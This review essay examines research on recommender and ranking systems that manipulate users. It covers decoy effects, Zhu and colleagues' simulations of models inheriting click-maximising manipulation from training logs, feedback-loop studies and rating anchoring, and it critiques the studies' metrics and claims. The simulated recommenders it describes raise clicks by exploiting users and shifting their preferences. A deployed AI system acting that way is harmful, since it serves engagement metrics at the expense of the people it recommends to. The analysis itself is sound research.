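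| Dataset | Participants | Clicked, with a decoy | Clicked, no decoy | Odds of a click with a decoy, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| THUIR2016 | 25 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 1.44 times as high |
| THU-KDD | 50 | 22.7% | 20.7% | 1.24 times as high |
| THUIR2018 | 28 | 30.6% | 17.5% | 2.41 times as high |

All three adjusted effects are statistically significant, but only the last dataset shows a significant difference before adjustment. Participants also rated targets with a decoy as more useful, but this result overlaps with the first because Chen and colleagues gave every page that nobody clicked a usefulness score of zero.

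In the third dataset, they could also compare tasks by difficulty. The effect on clicks was strong in the easier tasks and almost absent in the harder ones. They suggest that hard tasks make people think more carefully, which protects them from the decoy. A decoy also raised its target's usefulness ratings more when people knew little about the topic.

People may have clicked on the targets more often simply because they were better pages, which weakens all of these results. A page counted as a target only if it was much more relevant than something near it, so targets were usually good pages. A comparison page could be up to two grades less relevant than the target it matched, on a scale of only four or five grades, and the regression did not adjust for relevance. Chen and colleagues say they do not know whether the relationship is causal and that they chose many of their thresholds arbitrarily.

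They also asked how often search systems produce decoy pairs by accident. They ran six retrieval models on 97 topics from the TREC 2019 and 2020 deep learning tracks, a standard set of search tests, and scored each model's results with a measure they call DEJA-VU:

DEJA-VU = 1 − exp(decoy pairs − highly relevant results)

A higher score is meant to indicate lower vulnerability. For the top ten results, TCT-ColBERT, a neural model that matches texts by meaning, scored highest, with 0.974 on the 2019 topics and 0.914 on the 2020 topics. BM25, an older formula that matches words, scored lowest, with 0.885 and 0.756.

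These scores mostly rank the systems by search quality and are weak evidence about decoys. The measure counts at most one decoy per relevant result, so it depends only on how many highly relevant results have no decoy, and a system can improve its score just by finding more good pages. BM25 returned the fewest decoy pairs near the top of the list. SPLADE++, another neural model, returned the most on the 2020 topics and still came second. Chen and colleagues introduced the measure because a raw count of decoys would reward a system that finds nothing relevant, which is a fair concern. But the scores also can't show inheritance, since none of the six models was trained on clicks from pages with decoys.

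### Decoys among real flights

*No evidence of attraction effect among recommended options* (Rafai, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2021) reports a field experiment that more closely matches the simulated traveller. ("Attraction effect" is another name for the decoy effect.) The experiment ran on a flight comparison site that recommends the cheapest and the fastest itinerary above its list of results. Some users saw only those two recommendations, while others also saw a third, "featured" itinerary, which was worse than one of the two in both time and price, or worse in one and equal in the other. The main analysis covers 146,851 searches.

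The decoy made no detectable difference. About 17% of users clicked through to a seller at least once, whether or not they saw a decoy. Among users who saw one, about 2% chose the itinerary it was meant to promote and about 2% chose the other recommended one. In each comparison, the data favoured no effect over an effect by roughly 40 to 1 or more. This ratio is based on the assumption that a real effect would be fairly large.

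Rafai and colleagues then divided the searches by the number of flights, the price, the device and several other features. They found the expected effect only among people searching more than 28 days ahead, where 2.26% chose the promoted itinerary and 1.72% the other. With so many comparisons, one result like this could easily be due to chance.

They offer several explanations for the difference from laboratory studies, most of which use hypothetical choices between two or three options described by numbers. Travellers spend real money, care about airlines and departure times, and can leave for another site. The decoy was also available further down the list for everyone, so the experiment changed only its prominence. This limits the test but makes it more relevant to recommenders, which usually rearrange existing items and cannot invent new ones. Zhu and colleagues' strategies also rearrange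 existing items.

In a randomised laboratory experiment, Mousavi, Adamopoulos and Bockstedt (*The Decoy Effect and Recommendation Systems*, 2023) found that a decoy increased demand for its target when everyone saw the same recommendations, but reduced it when the recommendations were personalised. They suggest that an obviously poor recommendation can make people doubt the system. If so, a recommender trained on clicks from real, personalised slates might learn to avoid decoys.

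The field experiment is the strongest evidence here about real behaviour, and it gives little reason to think that decoys are a major source of manipulation on live platforms. But the booking site with high-commission hotels showed that inheritance doesn't require a decoy. If a log contains only slates with the middle option, the printed click probabilities imply that a model ranking by average clicks will rank the cheap option highest once that option comes first in more than about 55% of the slates.

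## Search result lists: a click simulator trained on real logs

The transport experiment depended on a weakness that Zhu and colleagues had built into their simulated user. Their second experiment used a simulator trained on real people's clicks on Sogou, a Chinese search engine. They built no particular weakness into this simulator, so if some orders of results get extra clicks, either the simulator learned this from the logs or the effect is an error in the simulator.

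### The simulator and the two strategies

*An Adversarial Imitation Click Model for Information Retrieval* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the simulator, called AICM. It has two neural networks. The generator processes a results page from top to bottom and predicts whether the searcher will click each result, given the query, the results so far and the earlier clicks. The discriminator is trained to distinguish generated clicks from real ones, and training rewards the generator for clicks that the discriminator classifies as real. The training data came from TianGong-ST, a public collection of 147,155 Sogou search sessions.

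Zhu and colleagues took 35,000 queries from this collection and treated each one as a user. AICM has no data about the person behind a query, so a "user" is an average of everyone who searched for the same thing. Each query has ten candidate results. In each round the program picks five at random and shows all five, so a ranking model controls only their order. The log contains ten such slates per query, and 85% of it goes into training.

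The unbiased strategy orders the five results by initial preference. The manipulative strategy tries all 120 possible orders on the simulator and shows the one with the most expected clicks. This would require a perfect model of users, which no real platform has, so the strategy is best understood as an upper limit.

### Results from a log that is half manipulative

At a mix ratio of 0.5, five of each query's ten slates come from the manipulative strategy. Zhu and colleagues trained DeepFM and SetRank again and added LambdaFM, which is point-wise like DeepFM but learns by comparing results in pairs. The last two columns also show the share of the gap.

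| Model or strategy | CTR | FCTR | Manipulation Score | Share of the CTR gap | Share of the FCTR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased strategy | 0.1961 | 0.8383 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| DeepFM | 0.2010 | 0.7467 | 1.1217 | 14% | 32% |
| LambdaFM | 0.2012 | 0.7188 | 1.1537 | 14% | 41% |
| SetRank | 0.2031 | 0.7293 | 1.1382 | 19% | 38% |
| Manipulative strategy | 0.2323 | 0.5500 | 1.3838 | 100% | 100% |

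The order of results strongly affects this simulated user's clicks. With the same five results, the manipulative strategy gets 18% more clicks than the unbiased one, and the favourites' share of clicks falls from 84% to 55%.

A model that reproduced the average slate in the log would cover half of each gap. All three models cover less than that, so at this mix ratio they weaken the manipulation in their data. They also lose favourites much faster than they gain clicks. The transport options showed a similar imbalance when a model promoted the cheap option without placing the decoy beside it.

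Zhu and colleagues conclude from the table that a re-ranking model exploits users more than a point-wise one, since SetRank gets more clicks than DeepFM and a smaller share of those clicks go to favourites. But LambdaFM, which is also point-wise, has the lowest FCTR of the three models and the highest Manipulation Score. Zhu and colleagues discount its extra loss of favourites because it gets fewer clicks than SetRank. That is reasonable, but it means setting aside the score they call their core metric. Calculating the score from the average CTR and FCTR, which removes the effect of the cut-off at zero, gives 1.094 for LambdaFM and 1.091 for SetRank, practically a tie.

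The differences in clicks are also tiny. SetRank gets about one more click than DeepFM in every 95 slates, and LambdaFM gets one more than DeepFM in every 1,000. Zhu and colleagues describe SetRank's CTR as "much higher" than DeepFM's. But they report one figure per model without a margin of error, so a second training run might change the order of the models.

Zhu and colleagues conclude more broadly that good results on traditional metrics can come with manipulation, but their full set of offline results points the other way. They measured how well each ranking put clicked results near the top, using a standard score called NDCG, where higher is better. The unbiased strategy scored highest (0.5884), followed by SetRank (0.5835), LambdaFM (0.5749) and DeepFM (0.5685). The manipulative strategy scored lowest (0.5476), although it had produced half of the log, probably because it gets many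 of its clicks further down the page, where NDCG gives less credit. So an offline test does not always favor a model that copies the manipulation in its log, and here it would have led an engineer to reject the most manipulative option.

### How much of the loss is ordinary error

The models had little training data for each query. Each query had ten slates of five results, so each of its ten candidates appeared about five times. At a CTR of roughly 20%, that is about one click per result, and slightly less after setting aside the test data. A model can hardly rank ten results accurately from so few clicks unless it can also learn from other queries. DeepFM ranked a clicked result above an unclicked one 66% of the time and SetRank did so 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these errors are unavoidable because the simulator draws its clicks at random.

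Separating such errors from inherited manipulation requires the results at mix ratio 0, which Zhu and colleagues plot but don't list. They do report that SetRank has the highest FCTR when the log is clean, and they attribute this to its better fit to unmanipulated data. DeepFM and LambdaFM therefore lose more favourites than SetRank before any manipulation enters the log, so for those two models at least, part of the 32% and 41% in the table is ordinary ranking error.

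The same comparison gives better evidence about re-ranking models than the table does. SetRank's FCTR is higher than DeepFM's when the log is clean and 0.0174 lower at a mix ratio of 0.5. SetRank must therefore have lost more favourites to the manipulative data than DeepFM did, by more than 6% of the gap between the two strategies. This supports Zhu and colleagues' claim that models which take more into account are more sensitive to manipulation in their data. It doesn't settle the comparison with LambdaFM, which has a lower FCTR than SetRank at both points.

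As the mix ratio rises, all three models get more clicks, but a smaller share of those clicks goes to favourites. This is the experiment's main evidence of inheritance, and a shortage of data can't explain it, because the amount of data stays the same. But FCTR may be falling either because the models have learned the manipulative order or because they have learned users' preferences less accurately, since clicks on manipulated slates are a poorer guide to what users like.

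Rising clicks are a better sign that a model has learned the trick, though a careless shuffle might also raise them. Zhu and colleagues could have checked this easily by running the simulator on shuffled slates and reporting the CTR and FCTR.

### Two meanings of the mix ratio

That reading of the clean end of the curves depends on correcting a mistake in the paper. Zhu and colleagues define a mix ratio of 0 as clean and 1 as fully manipulated, and their description of the overall trend follows this definition. But they also write that SetRank has the highest FCTR when the mix ratio is "very close to 1.0", and explain that it fits the data well when the data are "clean of manipulations". Later, they set the mix ratio to zero and call the training data "purely greedy", meaning that they all come from the manipulative strategy. Both passages appear in the first and revised versions of the paper.

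A third claim has the same problem. To show that data matter more than the choice of model, Zhu and colleagues say that SetRank is always more manipulative than DeepFM at small mix ratios, but DeepFM trained at 0.1 is more manipulative than SetRank trained at 0.2. Under their definition, DeepFM would be more manipulative despite having the cleaner log, which would count against their conclusion. If the mix ratio meant the share of unbiased slates, DeepFM's log would be 90% manipulative and SetRank's 80%, and the example would support their conclusion.

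Most likely, an earlier draft used the opposite definition and some passages still use it. All three claims would then make sense. But a reader who takes the definition literally will conclude that SetRank resists manipulation best when its log is heavily manipulated.

The passage about "purely greedy" data refers to a separate test. Zhu and colleagues recorded where each model placed the user's favourite and least favourite results, from position 1 (top) to 5 (bottom). The first two rows of the table follow from the set-up and are not in their paper.

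| Ranking | Average position of the favourite | Average position of the least favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased strategy | 1 | 5 |
| Random order | 3 | 3 |
| DeepFM, manipulative log | 2.5621 | 3.4738 |
| SetRank, manipulative log | 2.9990 | 2.9964 |

SetRank's averages are what shuffling would produce. With one slate for each of the 35,000 queries, chance alone would typically move an average about 0.008 from 3, and both of SetRank's are closer than that. Zhu and colleagues instead take the averages as a sign that SetRank manipulates more than DeepFM, because it puts favourites lower and disliked results higher.

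SetRank's average of 3 doesn't prove that it was shuffling, because a strategy that puts the favourite first on half the slates and last on the other half has the same average. The manipulative strategy's own average is missing. If it is also about 3, SetRank may have learned that strategy's order well. If it is near 4, SetRank has learned the order only partly or not much at all. DeepFM still places favourites above the middle even though it saw only manipulated slates, so the preferences evidently remain visible in the clicks.

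### Why a worse order wins clicks

To explain how the manipulative order works, Zhu and colleagues describe one query and two of its results, one that the user likes best and one of medium appeal. When the best result comes first, the simulated user rates the pair lower than when the medium result comes first. In the first version of the paper, the two ratings add up to 1.96 with the favourite first and 2.26 with the medium result first, a rise of 15%. (Some individual ratings exceed 1, so they can't be click probabilities, and the paper doesn't explain the scale.)

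They compare this to the decoy effect, but there is a more mundane explanation. People stop searching if the first result answers their question, and click on the next one if it only half answers it. Researchers have long built this into models of search. *Evaluating the Robustness of Click Models to Policy Distributional Shift* (Deffayet, Renders and de Rijke, 2023) tests a standard one, in which people read down the page until a result satisfies them. AICM takes earlier clicks into account, so it could easily have learned this pattern from Sogou's logs.

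If this is the explanation, the manipulative strategy gets its extra clicks by making people work harder for an answer. That would still serve them badly, but it would not exploit a weakness in how people choose, since clicking again after a poor result is sensible. Neither one example nor the Manipulation Score can distinguish the two explanations. It would help to know whether the extra clicks occur only after users click a disappointing first result or also when they skip it.

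### How well the simulator matches real searchers

Zhu and colleagues conclude that "real users can also be heavily manipulated", but no real user saw any of their slates. The conclusion depends on whether AICM correctly predicts how people would respond to result orderings that Sogou did not show them.

AICM predicts clicks well on pages in Sogou's own order. Dai and colleagues measured its perplexity, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 2 for a coin toss. AICM scored 1.1747 on sessions held out from training, and the best of eight other click models scored 1.1832.

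The experiment requires much more from the simulator. The training data contain about 283,000 searches for roughly 36,000 different queries, or about eight results pages per query, and Sogou probably showed the results in much the same order each time. Five results picked from ten can form 30,240 ordered slates, and AICM has to extrapolate for nearly all of them.

Dai and colleagues tested AICM on shuffled pages, for which no real clicks had been recorded. They had AICM generate clicks on these pages, then measured how closely those clicks resembled real ones by training a second click model on one set and testing it on the other. AICM did better than two other neural models, and its results stayed stable. However, the real clicks came from pages in their original order, so a simulator that ignored the shuffling could also pass this test. The stable results are therefore weak evidence of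 accuracy.

Deffayet and colleagues tested the problem directly by combining real relevance ratings with artificial users whose behaviour they had specified, so they knew the true chance of a click in any order. They did not test AICM itself, but they point out that it reduces to an older model, NCM, when its only inputs are the query, the results and the clicks. In one test, they trained click models on pages that mostly put the best results first, then tested them on pages with the order reversed. NCM had predicted clicks better than a very simple model based on position in the original order, but it did worse on the reversed pages. Across a range of settings, they found NCM "particularly brittle" when the training pages came from a good ranking system, as pages from a commercial search engine usually do.

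They also searched a large sample of possible orders for the one each click model predicted would get the most clicks, as the manipulative strategy does with AICM, and showed that order to the artificial users. For the more flexible models, including NCM, this order sometimes got no more clicks than a ranking by relevance, or got fewer. Searching many options tends to pick out those the model overrates, a problem known as the optimiser's curse. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, AICM also supplies the clicks, so the experiment can't reveal its errors. With real searchers, part of the 18% gain might disappear.

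AICM's adversarial training, which Deffayet and colleagues did not test, may make it more robust than NCM. Dai and colleagues show mathematically that this training limits how errors build up as the simulator moves down a page and relies on its own earlier predictions. Deffayet and colleagues reply that this buildup of errors is a different problem from a change in the order of results.

The same doubt applies to the initial preferences. AICM processes results from the top down, so a result in first place gets the same click probability as it would alone. A result's initial preference is therefore AICM's estimate of how often people would click on it at the top of the page. Many of the candidates probably seldom appeared there. If AICM attributes clicks to a result's appeal when they were due to its good position, the initial preferences partly reflect Sogou's ranking, and even the unbiased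 strategy will pass that influence on.

Human assessors rated some of the results for relevance, and AICM's rankings agreed with them slightly better than those of the other click models. But a good search engine already puts relevant results first, so a click model can match the assessors by copying the engine. On logs from Naver, a South Korean search engine, Deffayet and colleagues found that scoring each result by how often and how prominently the engine had shown it agreed better with the assessors than NCM did. *An Offline Metric for the Debiasedness of Click Models* (Deffayet, Hager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure intended to detect click models that have not separated a result's relevance from the engine's placement of it.

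These doubts mostly concern the size of the effect in real people. They matter less for the finding that models drift towards the strategy behind their log, because AICM simulated the same user at every mix ratio. That comparison only requires AICM to respond consistently to the order of results. Estimating how far real searchers can be swayed would require showing them rearranged results and counting their clicks.

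## Sessions of many rounds: how clicks and preferences move over time

In the transport and search experiments, a recommender could only rearrange a slate, and users' tastes did not change between slates. During a real session, what people have just seen affects what they want next and how long they stay, so a recommender can give up clicks now to get more later. Zhu and colleagues simulated sessions in two experiments, first with users whose behaviour they wrote by hand and then with a simulator trained on logs from online games.

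### Ten topics and a limited supply of time

The hand-written simulation has 100 items, ten on each of ten topics, and each user has a preference for each topic. In every round, the program draws ten items at random and the recommender shows the user one of them. Users start with a fixed time budget, and a session ends when the budget runs out or after 20 rounds. Each item uses up part of the budget, and higher-quality items use less. The recommender can't see an item's quality, which varies around an average for its topic.

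The manipulative strategy here chooses items by planning ahead. For each item, it estimates the clicks it would collect in the rest of the session if it kept showing the same topic, given that topic's average quality.

Suppose a user has a budget of 12 minutes. She clicks on 60% of the gossip items she sees and 45% of the nature films, but a gossip item uses up two minutes and a nature film only one. On average, she clicks 3.6 times in six rounds of gossip and 5.4 times in 12 rounds of nature films. The planner shows her nature films, although a strategy that followed her tastes would show her gossip.

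Gossip gets more clicks than nature films in each of the first six rounds. The gossip viewer has left by the seventh, and nature films get more clicks from then on. The totals are equal after eight rounds. A test that stopped after six rounds would show gossip with a third more clicks, even though nature films get 50% more over the whole session.

The experiment produced the same kind of reversal. The planner's CTR was below the unbiased strategy's for nine rounds and above it from the tenth. A platform that tested both strategies for only nine rounds would have concluded that the planner performed worse and dropped it. Over the full 20 rounds, the planner's CTR was 6% higher. If the published CTR is an average over all 20 rounds, clicks per user rose from about 7.3 to 7.7, so even a long test would have to detect a gain of less than half a click per user.

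The planner's advantage also depends on how CTR is calculated. When Zhu and colleagues plot CTR by round, they count a user who has left as someone who saw an item and did not click, whereas CTR normally covers only items that people were shown. On the normal measure, gossip would score 60% and nature films 45% in every round, so nature films would never come out ahead, however long the test. A platform that judges recommenders by normal CTR may therefore reject this kind of planning, while one that judges them by total clicks or time spent may keep it.

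Whether the planner harms anyone depends on what "quality" means. In the simulation, it means only that an item leaves the user with more time to spend on the service. A good documentary might have that effect, but so might a series people can't stop watching. If quality has its usual meaning, the planner's users resemble the listener who comes to love jazz, and their case also counts as manipulation under the formal assumption of Zhu and colleagues.

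They write that the planner "will actively change the user's preferences" to get more clicks. But they describe its calculation as based on topic quality and don't mention future preferences. The change may be only a by-product of showing people other topics.

### A model with a memory of the session

Zhu and colleagues trained two models, DNN and GRU, on a log that came half from the planner and half from the unbiased strategy. DNN is a plain neural network that predicts clicks from the features of the user and the item. GRU adds a recurrent network that processes the items the user has clicked on so far in the session. The shares of the gap are in brackets.

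| Model or strategy | CTR | FCTR | Preference Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased strategy | 0.3633 | 0.6692 | 0.0024 |
| DNN, no session history | 0.3725 (41%) | 0.5283 (36%) | 0.0074 (28%) |
| GRU, with session history | 0.3827 (85%) | 0.3195 (90%) | 0.0140 (65%) |
| Planner | 0.3860 | 0.2801 | 0.0203 |

The planner changed preferences more than eight times as much as the unbiased strategy did, though both shifts were tiny. Zhu and colleagues explain that preferences change only for the topics a user is shown, so most of the ranking stays the same.

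GRU covers most of the distance to the planner on all three measures, even though only half of its log came from the planner and nobody programmed it to plan. In the search experiment, by contrast, every model trained on a half-manipulative log covered less than half of each gap. GRU also predicted clicks slightly better than DNN in the offline test, ranking a clicked item above an unclicked one 62.3% of the time against 61.9%. An engineer would have chosen GRU on both offline and online results.

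Zhu and colleagues do not explain why GRU went so far. It may have learned to show more of whatever topic the user had just clicked on. After one click on a nature film, it would predict more such clicks and show more nature films, which would move the user's tastes further towards them. GRU could easily learn this habit from the planner's log, since the planner favours particular topics. Another possibility is that users stay longer with the planner. If they do, and "half" refers to sessions, the planner supplied more than half of the recorded rounds.

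A model that closely follows the latest click might stop recommending favourites even after training on a clean log. Checking this requires results at a mix ratio of 0, but Zhu and colleagues report this experiment only at 0.5. The experiment therefore shows that two models can learn very different behaviour from the same log, but not that either model's behaviour changes with the share of manipulative data. Their conclusion that the training data had a significant effect "in all scenarios" goes beyond the results they report here.

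### Recommending items to game players

The second experiment uses RL4RS, a simulated environment built from logs of games released by NetEase. A neural network called DIEN, trained on those logs, simulates the players by predicting clicks from a player's features, the items on the slate and the items the player clicked earlier. Each new click becomes part of that history, so the recommendations gradually change how the simulated player responds.

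The manipulative strategy tried every possible option with search results, but there are too many possible slates for a program to do the same here. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a recommender with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The recommender built each slate one item at a time and was rewarded for the number of clicks on the finished slate. Like the manipulative strategy in the search experiment, it may have made some of its gains through errors in the simulator.

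They then trained three kinds of model on PPO's log, each in two versions. GRU processes the click history in order. DIN gives more weight to past clicks that are relevant to the item it is scoring. BERT4Rec uses an architecture from language models and is trained to fill in hidden parts of the history. The static version uses only the history from before the session, while the dynamic version also uses the clicks made during it. The table gives the results when the whole log came from PPO, again with shares of the gap in brackets.

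| Model or strategy | CTR | FCTR | Preference Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased strategy | 0.4375 | 0.9998 | 0.6495 |
| GRU, static | 0.4643 (24%) | 0.6967 (70%) | 0.7575 (87%) |
| GRU, dynamic | 0.4855 (42%) | 0.6373 (84%) | 0.7655 (93%) |
| DIN, static | 0.4534 (14%) | 0.6917 (71%) | 0.7566 (86%) |
| DIN, dynamic | 0.4811 (38%) | 0.6738 (75%) | 0.7640 (92%) |
| BERT4Rec, static | 0.4574 (17%) | 0.6947 (71%) | 0.7558 (86%) |
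| BERT4Rec, dynamic | 0.4947 (50%) | 0.6106 (90%) | 0.7687 (96%) |
| PPO | 0.5515 | 0.5678 | 0.7736 |

Each dynamic model gets more clicks than its static version, and a smaller share of those clicks goes to favourites. Dynamic BERT4Rec comes closest to PPO. It reproduces about 90% of the fall in FCTR, which is a loss for the players, but only half of the rise in CTR, which is a gain for the platform.

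The three static models have almost the same FCTR, so the choice of architecture hardly matters without session information. It matters a good deal once the models use session clicks, which lower FCTR by 0.084 for BERT4Rec, 0.059 for GRU and only 0.018 for DIN.

An engineer choosing by offline test scores would have favored the dynamic models, which ranked a clicked item above an unclicked one about 93% of the time, compared with 83% for the static models. BERT4Rec had the best offline score on this measure and the highest CTR of any trained model. It also had the lowest FCTR and the largest Preference Shift. In the search experiment, by contrast, an engineer using offline scores would have rejected the most manipulative ranking.

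As in the search experiment, part of the fall in FCTR is probably ordinary error. The unbiased strategy had an FCTR of 0.9998, so nearly every click went to a favourite, presumably because the strategy showed little else. Any misjudgment of a player's tastes therefore lowers FCTR. This would help explain why static models, which can't react to what the player does in the session, still account for about 70% of the gap. But it doesn't easily explain why dynamic models, which predict clicks better, lose more favourites.

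### How much of the change in preferences to blame on manipulation

PPO's Preference Shift is 0.77, but even the unbiased strategy produces a baseline shift of 0.65. Every click changes the history that DIEN uses, which changes the simulated player's ranking of items, even when the player clicks only on favourites. Only the difference of 0.124 between the two strategies, 16% of PPO's total, can be attributed to manipulation. The penalties on preference change that some designers of planning recommenders propose would also have to allow for a baseline like this one.

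The difference between static and dynamic models is much smaller still. Session clicks add 0.013 to the shift for BERT4Rec, 0.008 for GRU and 0.007 for DIN. Zhu and colleagues again report no margins of error, but all three differences are in the same direction, which is somewhat reassuring.

Their results at other mix ratios raise a more serious doubt. The graph in Zhu et al. (2022), the first version of the paper, shows each model's preference shift minus the unbiased strategy's, on a scale that runs up to 0.18. PPO's own value is 0.124, and all four models in that version are below 0.12 when the whole log comes from PPO. Unless the graph and the table use different scales, at least one model must have changed preferences more than PPO did, and must have done so after training on a log with less PPO data.

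A model can hardly inherit a larger effect than its most manipulative teacher had. A more likely explanation is that showing players a wide or erratic selection also changes their favourites, because they click on things they would not otherwise have seen.

### When the static models are the more manipulative

Zhu and colleagues also varied the mix ratio from 0.2 to 1.0. When most of the log came from PPO, the dynamic models were more manipulative than the static ones, as in the table. When most of it came from the unbiased strategy, the static models were more manipulative, with higher CTR, lower FCTR and a larger Preference Shift.

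Zhu and colleagues suggest that this is overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. The unbiased strategy ignores players' recent clicks, so those clicks carry no information about its slates. A dynamic model might still find patterns in them and perform worse as a result.

This explains why the dynamic models got fewer clicks, but not why a larger share of those clicks went to favourites. A model that had only become less accurate should have lost clicks on favourites too.

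A simpler explanation may be that the models learn to recommend more of what the player has just clicked on. Almost every click in the unbiased strategy's sessions falls on a favourite, so a model trained on those sessions would keep recommending favourites. In PPO's sessions, 43% of clicks fall on other items, so a model trained on them would move away from favourites. This is a guess, but it explains both ends of the range with one mechanism, and it resembles the possible explanation for GRU's behaviour in the ten-topic experiment.

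Either way, the reversal rules out a general claim that more capable models manipulate more. Zhu and colleagues make two different claims on this point. The one in their detailed analysis, which the search results supported, is that models that take more information into account are more sensitive to manipulation in their data. Such models need not be larger or more complex. The reversal fits this claim well.

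However, they say in their summary that models which use recent behaviour lead users to choose fewer favourites and change their preferences more. That holds only when most of the log is manipulative. An engineer choosing between a static and a dynamic model would therefore need to know how manipulative the training log is, which a platform seldom knows.

### When each model trains the next

Both experiments stop after one generation, whereas on a platform the trained model would go on to collect the next log.

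The shares of the gap suggest what might happen if each model's log were used to train the next model. At a mix ratio of 0.5, the search models covered less than half of each gap, so their logs would be less manipulative than the ones they were trained on, and the manipulation might fade over several generations. GRU in the ten-topic experiment covered 65% to 90%, so its log would be more manipulative, and the manipulation might grow. This is only a rough guide, because a trained model's log is not a mixture of the two original strategies, and ordinary errors would also build up.

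A feedback loop can stop amplifying a bias without removing it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) gives a case study of a recommender with two groups of users, in which the loop reaches a skewed distribution and stays there. The more common view is that feedback loops make things steadily worse. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), for example, describes biases that "accumulate and propagate across iterations", so that popular items become more and more dominant.

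Several recent simulations retrain recommenders repeatedly, so they can show which of these happens. They measure how varied people's choices are and how much attention goes to popular items, not manipulation. A common measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all items get equal attention and approaches 1 when a few get nearly all of it.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, simulated two years of shopping on Amazon and listening on Last.fm, a music service. They started from real histories and retrained eight recommenders every month. An adoption rate set how often people followed a recommendation instead of choosing for themselves.

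Attention became more concentrated on popular items over the two years, but the increases slowed, which Barlacchi and colleagues interpret as the system approaching saturation. On Amazon, the recommender clearly contributed to this concentration. For SpectralCF, one of the eight models, the final Gini coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everybody did. Some of the slowdown is unavoidable because a coefficient of 0.95 has little room to rise.

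The result for individuals was less clear. Over time, each person's consumption became less evenly spread at any given adoption rate. Yet on Last.fm, people who followed more recommendations ended with more evenly spread listening than people who followed fewer. Barlacchi and colleagues call this gain illusory and attribute the decline over time to the feedback loop.

That conclusion seems too strong. The reported decline occurs at every adoption rate tested, including zero, where nobody follows recommendations. When simulated people choose for themselves, 40% of their options come from their past favourites and another 40% from popular items, which could narrow their choices even without recommendations. Like the Preference Shift of 0.65, a trend over time needs a baseline, which the comparison between adoption rates supplies.

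Growth also depends on the recommender. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, set the adoption rate at 80% and tracked how similar different shoppers' purchases became. Over 24 months, similarity stayed flat with NeuMF, the most accurate of the models, but rose steadily with LightGCN, which concentrated its recommendations on the 20 most popular items.

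That version retrained the models on only the most recent four months of data, whereas the 2026 version always kept the original data. Keeping some data from before the loop began might slow the loop's growth, but the two versions differ in too many other ways for a comparison to test this.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate shoppers. In each of 15 cycles, a recommender offered each shopper five Amazon products, the shopper chose one, and the recommender retrained on the choices. Two of the four recommenders score items in the conventional way. The other two are generative, meaning they represent each item as a short sequence of codes and produce that sequence step by step.

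Exposure generally became more concentrated with all four models, but by very different amounts. For toys and games, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.598 to 0.907 with SASRec, a conventional model, but only from 0.903 to 0.916 with OneRec, a generative one. OneRec's coefficient had less room to rise because its exposure was already concentrated at the start.

The overlap between the lists OneRec showed to different shoppers rose from about 0.048 to 0.103 by the fourth cycle, then fell back to 0.057 by the fifteenth, so not every effect kept growing. An experiment that stopped after four cycles would have shown overlap roughly doubling and missed the later fall.

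Yang and colleagues also compared three sizes of OneRec on the same products. After 15 cycles, the largest, with 3 billion parameters, was still using 233 of the 256 codes at the most detailed level, while the smallest, with 0.5 billion, was using 70. If size is taken as the measure of capability, the more capable model narrowed less, though its advantage was weaker on office products. These counts measure variety, so they don't show that larger models would inherit less manipulation.

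These simulated shoppers had to choose one of the five products in every cycle, even if they wanted none. The recommender then learned from each choice as if it were a preference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate the shoppers against real behaviour and ran each configuration only once, so the brief peak in overlap could be due to chance.

The simulation with the closest equivalent to the mix ratio is *EchoTrace* (Park, Lee and Lee, 2026), which studies recommenders that use language models. Park and colleagues retrained each system over five periods and could set what fraction of the new data came from its own recommendations. The rest came from people's real choices. In the main experiments the fraction was 1, and the simulation counted every recommended item as consumed. The paper presents this as a stress test, not as a realistic picture of a platform.

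They found that the bias towards popular items kept growing from the first period to the last. Users also separated into two increasingly distinct groups. In one system trained on film ratings, the distance between the groups in the model's internal representation of users rose from 3.73 to 9.29. With LightGCN, which does not use a language model, the separation was much weaker or absent.

Park and colleagues grouped users by where they ended up and then traced the groups backwards, which favours a finding of growing separation. They applied the same procedure to LightGCN, though, so the contrast between the systems is more informative than the growth itself. Five periods are too few to tell whether the separation would have levelled off.

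In these simulations, concentration usually grows at first. In the longest runs, its growth tends to slow at a level that varies with the model and the data. None of the simulations records what users wanted before the first recommendation and then tests whether later models exploit users more. Mirror could do this if the first log had a mix ratio of 0 and each trained model collected the log for the next. Because the first log would contain no manipulation, any that appeared later would have to come from the models' objectives or errors.

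## Ratings that the system itself has swayed

When people see a predicted rating, their own rating tends to move towards it. For example, a viewer might give a film four stars instead of three after seeing a high prediction. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) calls this effect "preference pollution". It is a problem for a model trained on ratings, which relies on them to reflect only the item. Ratings still look like a better record of taste than clicks, because people usually give them after watching the film or hearing the song.

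### How far a displayed prediction moves people

Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, asked users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, to re-rate films. Users who saw no prediction largely repeated their earlier ratings. When the researchers displayed a "prediction" one point above or below a user's earlier rating, the new rating tended to move toward it.

These users were recalling films they had seen some time before, so they may have relied on the prediction because their memories were vague. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues therefore tested people who had just watched or read something. Their workshop paper, *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011), describes three laboratory experiments, and a journal version followed as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013).

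In the first experiment, 206 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Beforehand, some read that a recommender predicted they would give it 4.5 stars out of 5, and others read that it predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. The first group rated the episode 3.48 on average and the second group 2.78, while people who saw no prediction rated it 3.22. Raising the displayed prediction by three stars thus raised the average rating by 0.70, or 0.23 per star.

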